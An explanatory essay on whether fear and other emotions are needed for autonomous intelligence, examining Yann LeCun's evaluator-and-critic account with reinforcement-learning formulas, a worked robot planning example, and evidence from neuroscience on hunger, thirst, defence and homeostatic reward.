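# Are emotions such as fear needed for general intelligence? Drives, reward prediction and the origin of emotion

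## The question and the ideas it rests on

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed that emotions come from two parts of an intelligent system: one that scores how good or bad its situation is, and one that learns to predict that score. In his view, any system with both parts will have emotions, including fear, and any system that acts intelligently on its own needs both. LeCun sketched the idea in *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where the "punchline" of the exchange was that there will be no autonomous intelligence without emotions.

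The proposal uses mechanisms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied similar mechanisms in animals and people, so there is a good deal of evidence to test the proposal against. But much of the disagreement is about what words mean, so it helps to define them before looking at any experiment.

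### Functional and felt emotion

Most people who talk about fear mean a feeling. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (2026), compares the word "emotion" with "memory". Remembering is an experience for a person. A laptop's memory is just a capacity to store information and use it later, and nobody supposes that the laptop experiences anything. "Emotion" can likewise mean a felt emotion, which is a conscious experience, or a functional emotion, which is an internal state that guides behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anything is felt.

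People who study animals have had to work with this split, because a rat cannot report how it feels. Paul, Sher and colleagues write in *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020) that most researchers on human emotion accept some version of the view that an emotion is a loosely coordinated set of changes in five things: subjective feeling, cognition (attention and the assessment of the situation), readiness to act, outward expression, and physiology. When a person is afraid, their heart speeds up, their attention goes to the threat, they become more likely to freeze or run, their voice and posture change, and they feel dread. These changes often occur together, but some can occur without the others. A researcher can measure the four components other than feeling in an animal and leave open whether it feels anything.

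Researchers disagree about what the word "fear" should mean. Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the classic work on fear in the brain, thinks the bare word already implies a conscious state, and prefers to speak of "survival circuits" in animals. *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* summarises the definitions of Ralph Adolphs, who uses "emotion" for a functional biological state and "feeling" for the experience. The disagreement makes little difference here, because if LeDoux is right, the unfelt state needs another name, but one can still ask whether an intelligent machine has to have it.

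It is harder to say how much a state must do to count as a functional emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, use the term quite loosely. They define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and are caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that this implies no subjective experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that this definition requires too little. They think the state must also interpret a situation flexibly, in its context, and then reorganise processing across the whole system. Fear, for example, should narrow attention, speed up decisions and shift motivation until the episode is over.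 They don't require conscious feeling or a racing heart. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds a caution that applies to both positions. A model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story or to the person it is talking with, which does not yet make the fear the model's own.

LeCun's proposal is about functional emotion. It describes what a predictor does and does not depend on whether the predictor feels anything, so doubts about machine consciousness are no objection to it. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, likewise rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they lack the capacity for feelings. Conversely, proving that intelligent machines must have functional fear would not settle whether any of them ever felt frightened.

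### Ability and autonomy

The claim is about *autonomous* intelligence, which is easily confused with human-level intelligence. Autonomy means choosing and pursuing actions without step-by-step instruction. General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level.

Several schemes for classifying AI systems treat autonomy as separate from capability or generality. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades a system's performance and generality, and puts autonomy on a separate axis. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists autonomy and generality as separate properties of an agent, alongside its efficacy and the complexity of its goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy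 as a design choice. In its account, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unattended in the background all day.

Suppose a system could answer hard questions in every field when asked, but otherwise did nothing. If it had no evaluator and no predictor of the evaluator's score, it would be strong evidence that general ability doesn't require them, but it wouldn't count against the claim about autonomy.

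The agent that has to ask permission is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though. Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by how little the user is involved, whereas LeCun is talking about the parts a system uses to choose its actions. An agent that needs approval for each step still has to choose which step to propose, and to do that it may well need parts that score outcomes and predict the scores.

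*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to build emotion into AI. Li, Sun and colleagues think narrow or purely computational tasks need no emotional mechanism, but highly autonomous general AI may need one. The mechanism they have in mind is a controlled system of internal drives and evaluation.

### What "needed" can mean

The word that causes the most trouble is "needed", since people on both sides of the argument slide between three meanings of it.

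The claim could be true by definition. If "fear" means a predictor's output when it forecasts something bad, then every system with such a predictor is capable of fear, and no experiment could show otherwise. We can still ask whether the definition is a good one. A program of a dozen lines can score its own state and learn to predict the score, but most people would hesitate to say that it has emotions. Goldenberg and Gross would deny that it does, because the program has no attention to narrow and no other processes to speed up, so nothing in it gets reorganised.

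Or emotions could be an unavoidable by-product of any sufficiently capable agent, as heat is of an engine, whether or not they do the agent any good. Sloman and Croucher took a view of this kind in *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), which traced emotions to the interaction of motives, beliefs and perceptions. When an agent fulfils or violates one of its motives, or only imagines doing so, the result can disturb processes that its other motives have started. These disturbances don't require a separate emotion module, because they arise in any agent with enough motives and limited means of serving them all.

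Emotions could also be needed in the sense that an agent without them would be less able. Most people mean this when they ask whether intelligence needs emotion, and engineers have more reason to care about this meaning than about the others.

LeCun's claim mixes the meanings. In it, the evaluator and the predictor are working requirements, because an agent that lacks them cannot act intelligently on its own. The emotions follow from those parts, but it is not clear how. In the interview LeCun calls the predictor the source of some emotion, which sounds like a by-product, then says that fear *is* an anticipation of bad things, which sounds like a definition. Either way, one could accept everything LeCun says about the parts and still deny that the emotions themselves contribute to intelligent behavior.

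Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for another. If researchers found fear-like states in every capable agent ever built, that would support the by-product view, but it would not show that the states were useful. If people who lose their emotional signals through brain damage then make bad decisions, human decision-making relies on those signals, or at least on the tissue that carries them. A machine with a different design might still decide well without them, and evidence from these patients could not settle what the word "emotion" ought to mean.

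Negative evidence is more informative. If nobody could find anything that worked like fear in even one fully autonomous agent with human-level ability, that would count against both the by-product view and the working requirement. It would not refute the definition, because a defender who found a predictor of bad outcomes inside the agent could say that the agent had been capable of fear all along. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the definition.

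### Reward, value and prediction error

The parts are easier to define than the words, because reinforcement learning specifies exactly what they compute. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the standard definitions. An agent in some state takes an action and enters a new state. Each such step comes with a reward, a single number for how good or bad the step was. Food might bring +10 and an electric shock −10. The reward is the number rather than the food itself, and in an animal that number has to come from the animal's own nervous system. The part that produces it is the reward evaluator.

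Rewards look only at the present step, and an agent that went by them alone would walk into any trap with bait in it. So it also needs value: the total future reward it can expect from a state. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step after that, and as 8.1 a step later still. In symbols, where r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the one after it, and so on, the value of a state s is

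V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, using a part called the critic. (In some of the literature that Moerland and colleagues survey, "critic" instead means the source of the reward.) LeCun's design has the same two parts but measures discomfort instead of reward, so its signs are reversed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a fixed module that computes the agent's immediate discomfort and a trainable critic that predicts the fixed module's future output.

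The critic learns from its mistakes. After each step the agent can compare what it expected with what it got, including the new outlook, and the difference is the prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent was in and s′ (read "s prime") is the state it is in now. V(s) is the value the critic gave the old state, which is what the agent expected. The reward that came with the step is r, and γV(s′) is the critic's estimate of everything still to come, discounted by one step. The error is δ (delta), which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The critic then adds αδ to V(s), where α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This moves the old estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γV(s′).

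Take an agent that sees a light and, one step later, gets food worth 10, after which the trial is over and there is nothing more to expect. The first time, the light means nothing to it, so V(light) = 0. The food is a complete surprise:

δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = +10

With a learning rate of 0.5, V(light) rises to 5. On the next trial the error is only +5 and the value rises to 7.5, and after enough trials V(light) is practically 10. Now the food arrives and δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The agent still gets its reward, but there is nothing left to learn from it. If one day the light comes on and no food follows,

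δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10

The agent has received a reward of zero, as it does most of the time, so nothing bad has happened to it in that moment. The error is large and negative only because the agent had expected 10.

By then, the light itself produces a positive prediction error. Suppose it comes on at long and unpredictable intervals, so that the agent expects roughly nothing while it waits. When the light appears, there is no food yet, so r = 0, but the agent now expects food, and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = +9. Neuroscientists have found brain signals that shift in much the same way, from the reward to the cue that predicts it.

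If a shock worth −10 replaces the food, every prediction error changes sign. Once the agent has learned, the warning light produces an error of −9 before the shock arrives, and an expected shock that doesn't come produces an error of +10. We might call the first error fear and the second relief.

The definition of value creates a problem with doing so. Value is an expected total, which is an average, so a certain loss of 5 on the next step and an even chance of losing 10 or nothing both have a value of −5. The critic therefore gives the same number for the certain harm and the uncertain one. LeCun holds that only the uncertain harm is frightening. If he is right, fear must depend on something that V(s) does not capture.

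## LeCun's account: an evaluator, a predictor and the emotions they produce

LeCun's remark about uncertain harm came near the end of a longer answer to Lex Fridman, who had asked what it would take to build a machine with human-level intelligence. LeCun replied with a list of parts and, about ten minutes later, described emotions as something those parts produce.

### The 2019 interview

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun lists four parts. The first is a hardwired calculator of contentment, which he places in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The second is a learned predictor of the calculator's output. The third is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. The fourth uses the world model and the predicted contentment to search for the best course of action.

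In LeCun's example, people keep their hands out of a fire because they know that it will burn and hurt. The world model predicts the burn, and the learned predictor turns the burn into an expectation of pain. The contentment calculator registers no pain at that moment, since the hand is still cool. The predictor learned from the calculator on some earlier occasion, when the person touched something hot.

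LeCun then lists three ways such an agent can be stupid. Its world model can be wrong. Its objective can fail to match what it actually wants to achieve, which he says would make a person a psychopath. Or it can have the right model and objective but still fail to find a good course of action. A bad predictor looks like a fourth way, though LeCun doesn't list it. For example, someone who knows that house spiders are harmless but panics at one anyway seems to have a good world model and a bad predictor.

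LeCun ties fear to uncertainty because, he says, people who are certain something bad is coming "kind of give up" and stop being afraid. Fridman objected that there is a lot of other mess around emotions, and LeCun answered that emotions are more or less the results of drives.

LeCun offers no evidence beyond common experience for the remark about giving up, and the parts on his list don't obviously produce it. A certain disaster should get a worse forecast than a possible one, and so should be more frightening. One possible explanation is that when every available action leads to the same disaster, all plans score alike and the part that chooses actions has nothing to choose between. But then the fear ends because of the lack of control rather than the certainty. A driver who is certain to hit a wall unless they brake still has good reason not to give up.

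### The 2022 design

Three years later, LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, worked the sketch up into a design. He presents it as a position paper and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work. Lower costs are better, and the total cost of a state s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, his version of the reward evaluator. TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

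IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each intrinsic term gives the agent a drive, a built-in tendency to seek or avoid certain states. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for force overloads ("pain"), low power ("hunger") and dangerous heat, and others that make standing up or being with people comfortable. The designer writes these terms and learning never changes them, as LeCun worries that the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad.

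A module called the configurator, which sets the agent up for each task, can change the weights u and v. This makes a drive count for more or less without altering what the drive measures. LeCun sees a risk that if the configurator could adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, the basic drives might become hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He prefers to leave that flexibility to the critic.

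In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment, and an agent finds out what reward an action brings only by trying it. LeCun puts the evaluator inside the agent, so the agent can evaluate states that its world model has only predicted.

The critic learns from memory. As the agent goes along, a short-term memory module stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves the state from some time τ (tau) and the intrinsic cost from d steps later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

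(IC(s[τ + d]) − TC(s[τ]))²

Suppose a robot has stepped on to wet tiles four times. Twice it fell on the next step, at an intrinsic cost of 20, and twice it stayed upright, at a cost of 0. With d = 1, the best single forecast for "on wet tiles" is the average, 10, even though the robot has never incurred a cost of 10. The mean squared error of that forecast is 100, against 200 for a forecast of either 0 or 20.

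LeCun also allows for more complex critics, which predict either a discounted total of later costs (the value V(s) with its sign reversed) or the whole distribution of those costs. The memory can also hold states that the world model only simulated, so a robot could learn to expect pain from something it had never touched.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the same robot has to carry a tray to a table. It can go directly across the wet tiles or around through a hallway. This example follows LeCun's sequence with invented numbers.

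The configurator sets every weight to 1. In LeCun's design the critic scores progress towards subgoals as well as forecasting discomfort, so the configurator also gives it a term for this errand, equal to the robot's distance from the table in metres. The perception module then turns camera images and sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. The robot is in the doorway with the tray, the tiles are wet and the battery is low. The intrinsic cost of this state is 1, all of it from the battery.

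Next, the actor, the module that chooses actions, proposes two plans of two moves each. For each plan the world model predicts the state after the first move, s[1], and the state after the second, s[2]. The cost module scores all four predicted states:

| Predicted state | Impact (IC₁) | Battery (IC₂) | Later impact (TC₁) | Distance left (TC₂) | Total C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, s[1]: edge of the tiles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
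| Direct, s[2]: on the wet tiles | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Detour, s[1]: hallway entrance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Detour, s[2]: along the hallway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its predicted states, F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]). The direct plan costs 18 and the detour costs 14, so the actor chooses the detour. It sends only the first move to the robot's legs. Once the robot reaches the hallway, perception estimates the new state and the cycle starts again, so the robot can still change course if the hallway is blocked. The memory stores the states and costs for the critic's next round of training.

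With two plans, the actor can compare their totals. If it were choosing the length and speed of each step, it could calculate how changing each value affects the total, then adjust the values to lower it. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can make this calculation.

LeCun's account identifies the 10 in the table with fear. Nothing hurts the robot at this point, since the impact column is zero throughout and the robot is not on the tiles. But without the 10, the direct plan would have a total cost of 8 and the robot would choose it. Other costs can outweigh the 10. If the errand is urgent and the configurator doubles the weight on distance, the total is 24 for the direct plan and 26 for the detour, so the robot crosses the tiles even though the predicted harm is unchanged.

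Because the 10 is an average, it is the same for the wet tiles as for a floor where a cost of 10 is certain. The design could represent this difference in other ways. The world model can predict several possible next states, and a critic that predicted the distribution of later costs would distinguish a certain 10 from a gamble between 0 and 20. LeCun does not connect either of these with fear.

The sum can also count the same cost twice, because it includes the critic's forecast at every step, and the forecast at one step may cover a cost that the world model simulates at the next. If the simulation had run one move further and included a fall, the sum would have counted the fall both as a forecast and as a simulated cost. A planner can avoid this by including the critic's forecast only at the last simulated state. This change does not affect the argument about emotion.

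Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a quick policy to copy the planner's choices. After enough detours, the robot would turn into the hallway out of habit, without using the world model or the cost module. It would then avoid the tiles without predicting a fall, and an observer could not tell from its path whether anything like fear was involved.

### Emotion in the paper

LeCun discusses emotion in two short paragraphs, in a part of the paper that he calls somewhat speculative. He traces pain, pleasure and hunger, which he calls "instantaneous emotions", to brain structures that work like the intrinsic cost. He traces fear and elation to structures that anticipate outcomes, as the critic does. The agents he proposes would have both parts, so he concludes that they will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions".

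The fixed part of LeCun's design would also produce some fears. He lists "instinctive fears" among the intrinsic costs for a robot and suggests a high intrinsic cost for being close to fire. A robot with that cost would be uncomfortable near a flame before its critic had learned anything. The hand in the 2019 example might therefore stay out of the fire because of a fixed cost or because of what the critic has learned.

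LeCun also drops the condition about uncertainty in the paper. In his 2019 account, fear required some doubt about whether the harm would come, whereas in the paper anticipating an outcome is enough. He gives no reason for the change, which may only be for brevity.

LeCun's comparisons with the brain also changed. In 2019 he placed the contentment calculator in the basal ganglia. In the paper he first likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a small structure best known for its part in fear, and later assigns it to basal ganglia structures "including the amygdala". He places the critic in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Neuroscientists would have to judge whether these locations are right, but the design would work the same way even if they are wrong.

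### Later statements, and what exists so far

LeCun put the claim more bluntly when he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, though he called it an opinion that many people might reject. He said intelligent autonomous machines will have emotions: fear when the critic predicts a bad outcome, elation when it predicts a good one, and attachment if their designers give them a drive to relate to people. To explain the critic, he said that if he pinched Fridman's arm, Fridman would pull it away the next time LeCun reached over, because his predictor of pain would have learned to expect another pinch.

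In the same conversation LeCun ridiculed the emotion chip of Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, who can switch it off. If emotions are the critic's output, an agent can't lose them all and keep its foresight. But the weights in LeCun's design would allow something close to Data's chip. If an engineer set the weight on predicted impact to zero, the robot in the kitchen would walk straight on to the tiles and fall about half the time. Without that one fear the robot would act more recklessly, but it would still act autonomously, with a goal, a world model and a measure of damage.

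At a Johns Hopkins panel a few years later, when OpenAI's o3 was new, LeCun called emotions an "inseparable component" of the design of future AI systems. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he believes that such systems will need emotions to set goals and understand consequences. That would be a stronger claim than the one in the paper, where the costs direct the agent and produce its emotions. But the stronger wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that LeCun's view had changed.

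LeCun's vocabulary did change after 2024. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) still treated "objectives" and "drives" as the same thing. By 2026 he had left Meta and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* describes as a Paris start-up launched that January and focused mainly on world models. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University that April, presents agents with a task objective, which defines the job, and guardrail objectives, which keep them safe. The slides mention the critic only once, in advice about when to adjust it, and don't mention emotions.

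That is consistent with the 2022 paper, which already counted safety guardrails among the basic drives. A permanent guardrail has the same function as an intrinsic cost. A task objective is not a drive, because a person can set a new one for each job.

LeCun did discuss one motive in 2026, curiosity. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he described a form of it as trying actions whose outcomes one cannot predict reliably, as babies do when they throw toy after toy off a high chair. In 2019 he had said that uncertainty about a bad outcome creates fear. Uncertainty about the same action could therefore both attract and repel an agent, and in the 2022 design the weights would determine which effect was stronger.

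None of the systems LeCun presents contains the full design, which he calls a long-term vision in the 2026 slides. They are world models and some robot planners. DINO-WM, for example, encodes an image of the current scene and an image of the target scene, then searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to the target. V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

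A planner like DINO-WM evaluates outcomes by their distance to the target. It has no pain term and no critic to forecast discomfort, so by LeCun's account it could not be afraid. The configurator is even further from being built. In 2022 LeCun called it the most mysterious part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. His claim that agents of this type will inevitably have emotions is therefore a prediction about machines that nobody can yet examine.

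### The argument from autonomy

In the paper, LeCun makes the claim about agents "of the type proposed here", but in interviews he extends it to autonomous intelligence in general. To justify the broader claim, he needs a reason why any autonomous agent must have these parts. The steps are scattered across his papers and talks, but together they make a serious argument.

An agent that acts without instructions has to choose between actions in situations its designers did not foresee. To choose well, it must be able to predict what each action would lead to. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun said at the 2026 lecture that acting without this ability might even be dangerous. The agent also needs an evaluator, because it could forecast a fall perfectly and still have no reason to avoid it unless something in the agent counted falls as bad. It could learn much of what to count as bad,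 but only by some standard of success. Since it cannot have learned every such standard from an earlier one, at least one must be present from the start.

Many consequences also come later than an agent can practically simulate. LeCun's example is a child who gets up for school without liking it, for the sake of something years away. The agent therefore needs to learn to predict its own later evaluations. It will then respond to danger before any harm occurs. This response is fear, and the agent cannot lose it without also losing the foresight.

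Designers can build an agent without giving it an objective. They can program each behaviour by hand, but LeCun argues that such behaviour fails when conditions change, whereas an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it. They can also train an agent to copy experts. LeCun thinks such an agent will fail in situations its training did not prepare it for, a testable claim he also makes about language models.

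An autonomous agent almost certainly needs some way to evaluate outcomes, but it is less clear that the evaluation has to come from drives. A person can supply the standard for each job, as the users of robot planners do. LeCun could reply that a robot whose user picks its goals is not fully autonomous. But if "autonomous" means having goals of one's own, then an autonomous agent needs an internal source of goals by definition. Whether it also needs a critic depends on how far ahead it can simulate. An agent could do without one if all its choices played out within a few steps, though few real situations are like that.

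The step from a forecast of harm to fear has the least support. The robot's forecast of 10 arises before the harm and turns the robot away from it, as fear would. But Goldenberg and Gross also require an emotion to reorganise the rest of an agent's processing, which the forecast does not do. The configurator in LeCun's design could do this, because it receives input from every other module and can redirect perception and the world model and change the weights on the costs. But his paper never describes a high forecast from the critic causing the configurator to make these changes.

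## Drives in the brain: what scores the present state

LeCun's argument requires an agent to have at least one standard of success before it learns anything. Animals seem to start life with many. A rat doesn't have to learn that burns are bad, or that warmth is good when it is cold. A brain region that does the evaluator's job should respond to the animal's present condition, work without training, and influence the parts that learn and choose. The best candidates are the hypothalamus and the brainstem, although LeCun placed the evaluator in neither. The hypothalamus is a cluster of small cell groups at the base of the brain, and the brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord.

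### Hunger, thirst and temperature

The hypothalamus helps keep the body's internal conditions within narrow limits. Some of its cells respond to temperature. Cells in and around it respond to the concentration of salt in the blood, and an animal gets thirsty when that concentration rises.

Neuroscientists have mapped hunger in more detail. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how the arcuate nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, detects hormones that reflect fat stores, carbohydrate and hunger. According to *Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia* (2026), some cells there, called AgRP neurons, become active when an animal is short of energy, and feeding inhibits them. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (2025) links their activity to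 the unpleasantness of hunger and suggests that it could serve as a teaching signal. In LeCun's terms, such a signal is an intrinsic cost, much like the robot's low battery.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, traced how this signal reaches the rest of the brain in mice. They used a drug to switch on AgRP neurons and measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward, in a region called the nucleus accumbens. With no food present, the average dopamine level did not rise. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual, but the response to cocaine was smaller. When they switched off the AgRP neurons of hungry mice, the dopamine response to food shrank.

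AgRP neurons act indirectly on the dopamine neurons in the midbrain, by inhibiting cells in a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus. The dopamine neurons then receive about half as many inhibitory signals. This appears to make them readier to respond, though Bacharach and colleagues could not explain why this happens only for food. In a further test, they silenced the dopamine neurons whenever a mouse approached food. The mice approached the food as often as before but ate less of it.

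Hunger therefore makes food count for more in the animal's score and cocaine for less, rather than just adding a fixed penalty. The configurator in LeCun's design similarly changes the weights on different costs, but in the mouse the state of the body does this, with no need for a module that represents the current task. Other drives work in much the same way. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal, and coolness to a hot one.

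### Pain and defence

Pain signals from the body enter the brain through the brainstem. One of its cell groups, the parabrachial nucleus, relays them to the hypothalamus and the amygdala, among other places. Another, the periaqueductal grey, coordinates freezing, flight and defensive attack. The brainstem also has a visual area, the superior colliculus, which helps trigger escape from a dark shape growing overhead. Laboratory mice run for shelter the first time they see such a shape, so they cannot have learned from experience that it predicts harm.

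The hypothalamus also takes part in defence. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, reviewed recordings from mice and proposed that groups of hypothalamic cells encode the intensity and duration of the states behind mating, aggression and defence against predators. The models that fit these recordings contain an approximate "line attractor", a range of activity levels at which the cells can stay for some time. A brief threat could push the cells to a high level of activity, which would then fade slowly after the threat had gone.

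These defensive states fit poorly with LeCun's account, which traces fear mainly to the critic. They can begin without any learned prediction, and they may outlast whatever triggered them. LeCun allows for "instinctive fears" in the intrinsic cost, but only as terms in a sum. A lasting state that changes how the whole animal behaves is closer than such a term to what Goldenberg and Gross mean by an emotion.

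### LeCun's two locations

Neuroscientists usually describe the basal ganglia, which LeCun matched to his evaluator in 2019, as selecting actions and learning from dopamine which ones lead to reward. In that role, the basal ganglia are more like LeCun's actor and critic than his evaluator. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), for example, treats the basal ganglia as a system in which the body's needs adjust values the animal has already learned.

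LeCun was partly right, because the nucleus accumbens is part of the basal ganglia and affects how pleasant a taste is. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, describe a "hedonic hotspot" in the nucleus accumbens, where the right chemical stimulation makes a pleasant taste more pleasant.

The amygdala, which LeCun chose in 2022, is an odd match for a part that must never learn, because its cells come to respond to sounds and places that have preceded pain. Its output can then set off defensive reactions through the hypothalamus and brainstem. This is mostly the critic's role. But the amygdala also receives some direct information about the body's needs. Some of its cells have receptors for aldosterone, a hormone that rises when the body is short of sodium.

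### Reward as a return to a set point

None of this anatomy tells us how to get from a bodily need to a reward. Keramati and Gutkin supply a formula. Their model treats the state of the body as a list of levels, H = (h₁, h₂, …), for things such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has an ideal level, or set point, written h₁*, h₂* and so on. Drive, which in this model is a quantity, is the distance from the set points:

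D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers m and n control how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. With one quantity and m = n = 1, drive is the gap between the actual level and the ideal one. The table shows the reward from the same 20-unit drink at three levels of hydration when the set point is 100. The last column uses n = 4 and m = 2, which makes drive the square of the gap.

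| Level before | Level after | Gap before | Gap after | Reward, plain gap | Reward, squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 95 | 115 | 5 | 15 | −10 | −200 |

At 95, the drink takes the animal past the set point and leaves it further away than before, so the reward is negative. Using the plain gap wrongly gives the drink the same reward at 60 as at 80. Squaring the gap fixes this by giving the thirstier animal a larger reward.

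Squaring also makes the animal averse to risk. At level 60, a guaranteed drink of 20 scores 1,200. An even chance of 40 or nothing scores 1,600 or 0, which averages 800, although the expected amount of water is the same. For an animal at its set point, a guaranteed loss of 10 scores −100, and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing averages −200. So an uncertain harm can score worse than a certain one without the brain representing uncertainty. But this gives LeCun's 2019 remark little support, because a guaranteed loss of 20 scores −400, the worst of the three.

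LeCun's agent tries to keep its discomfort low, whereas this one collects reductions in discomfort. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the two aims recommend the same behaviour as long as later rewards count for less. In discrete steps, the total discounted reward comes to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the discounted total of its later drives as small as possible. Without discounting, the rewards are (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … and everything cancels except the first drive and the last. A week of near-starvation followed by a large meal would then score as well as a week of regular meals.

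The brain has to judge how much a drink will reduce thirst before the drink is digested. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain scores the *expected* effect of a drink, which it estimates from taste and feel. The estimate may come from evolution or from earlier learning. If it is partly learned, the evaluator contains a little of the critic, and LeCun's division between fixed and trained parts is less sharp in animals than in his design.

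Distance from a set point is also only part of the score. People and animals keep eating tasty food when they are full. To reproduce this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for tasty food, independent of drive. This is reasonable, but it means that some rewards don't come from meeting a need.

### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge tested whether a drive can change the value of something without new learning. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. When one lever slid out of the wall with a certain sound, the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

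After at least 50 pairings, the rats got injections that made their bodies react as if they were dangerously short of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, at first with no liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not made them keener on levers in general. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, though they had not tasted the strong solution again.

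A critic that stores one value for each cue cannot produce this result. It would have learned a negative value for the salt lever, and prediction errors would change that value only after the rat had tasted salt in its new state. The rats must have remembered something about the salt itself and re-evaluated it. LeCun's design can do this if the intrinsic cost takes the body's sodium level into account. The world model predicts the taste of salt, and the evaluator scores that prediction according to what the body needs now. The rats must already have had the rule that salt is good when sodium is low, since they had no chance to learn it.

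Only one version of the homeostatic model passes the test. An agent that stores a value for each action in each bodily state has no values for a state it has never been in. But Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that predicts the outcome and then calculates how far it would reduce the present drive, and that version should approach the lever at once.

Robinson and Berridge prefer a different calculation, in which the brain adds log κ (kappa) to the remembered reward. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the remembered value stays the same. A large κ can turn a remembered −3 into, say, +2. Multiplying by a positive number could not do this, because a negative value would stay negative. The formula describes the reversal well, but it needs a κ that applies to salt and not to sugar, so the brain must know which taste the lever predicts.

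Keramati and Gutkin point to a case that this kind of theory handles badly. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. When a cue came before each daily alcohol injection, the drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue without alcohol pushed the animals' temperature above normal. The animals were not cold when the cue appeared, so no present need could have made warming up attractive, and they must have been responding to a need they had learned to expect.

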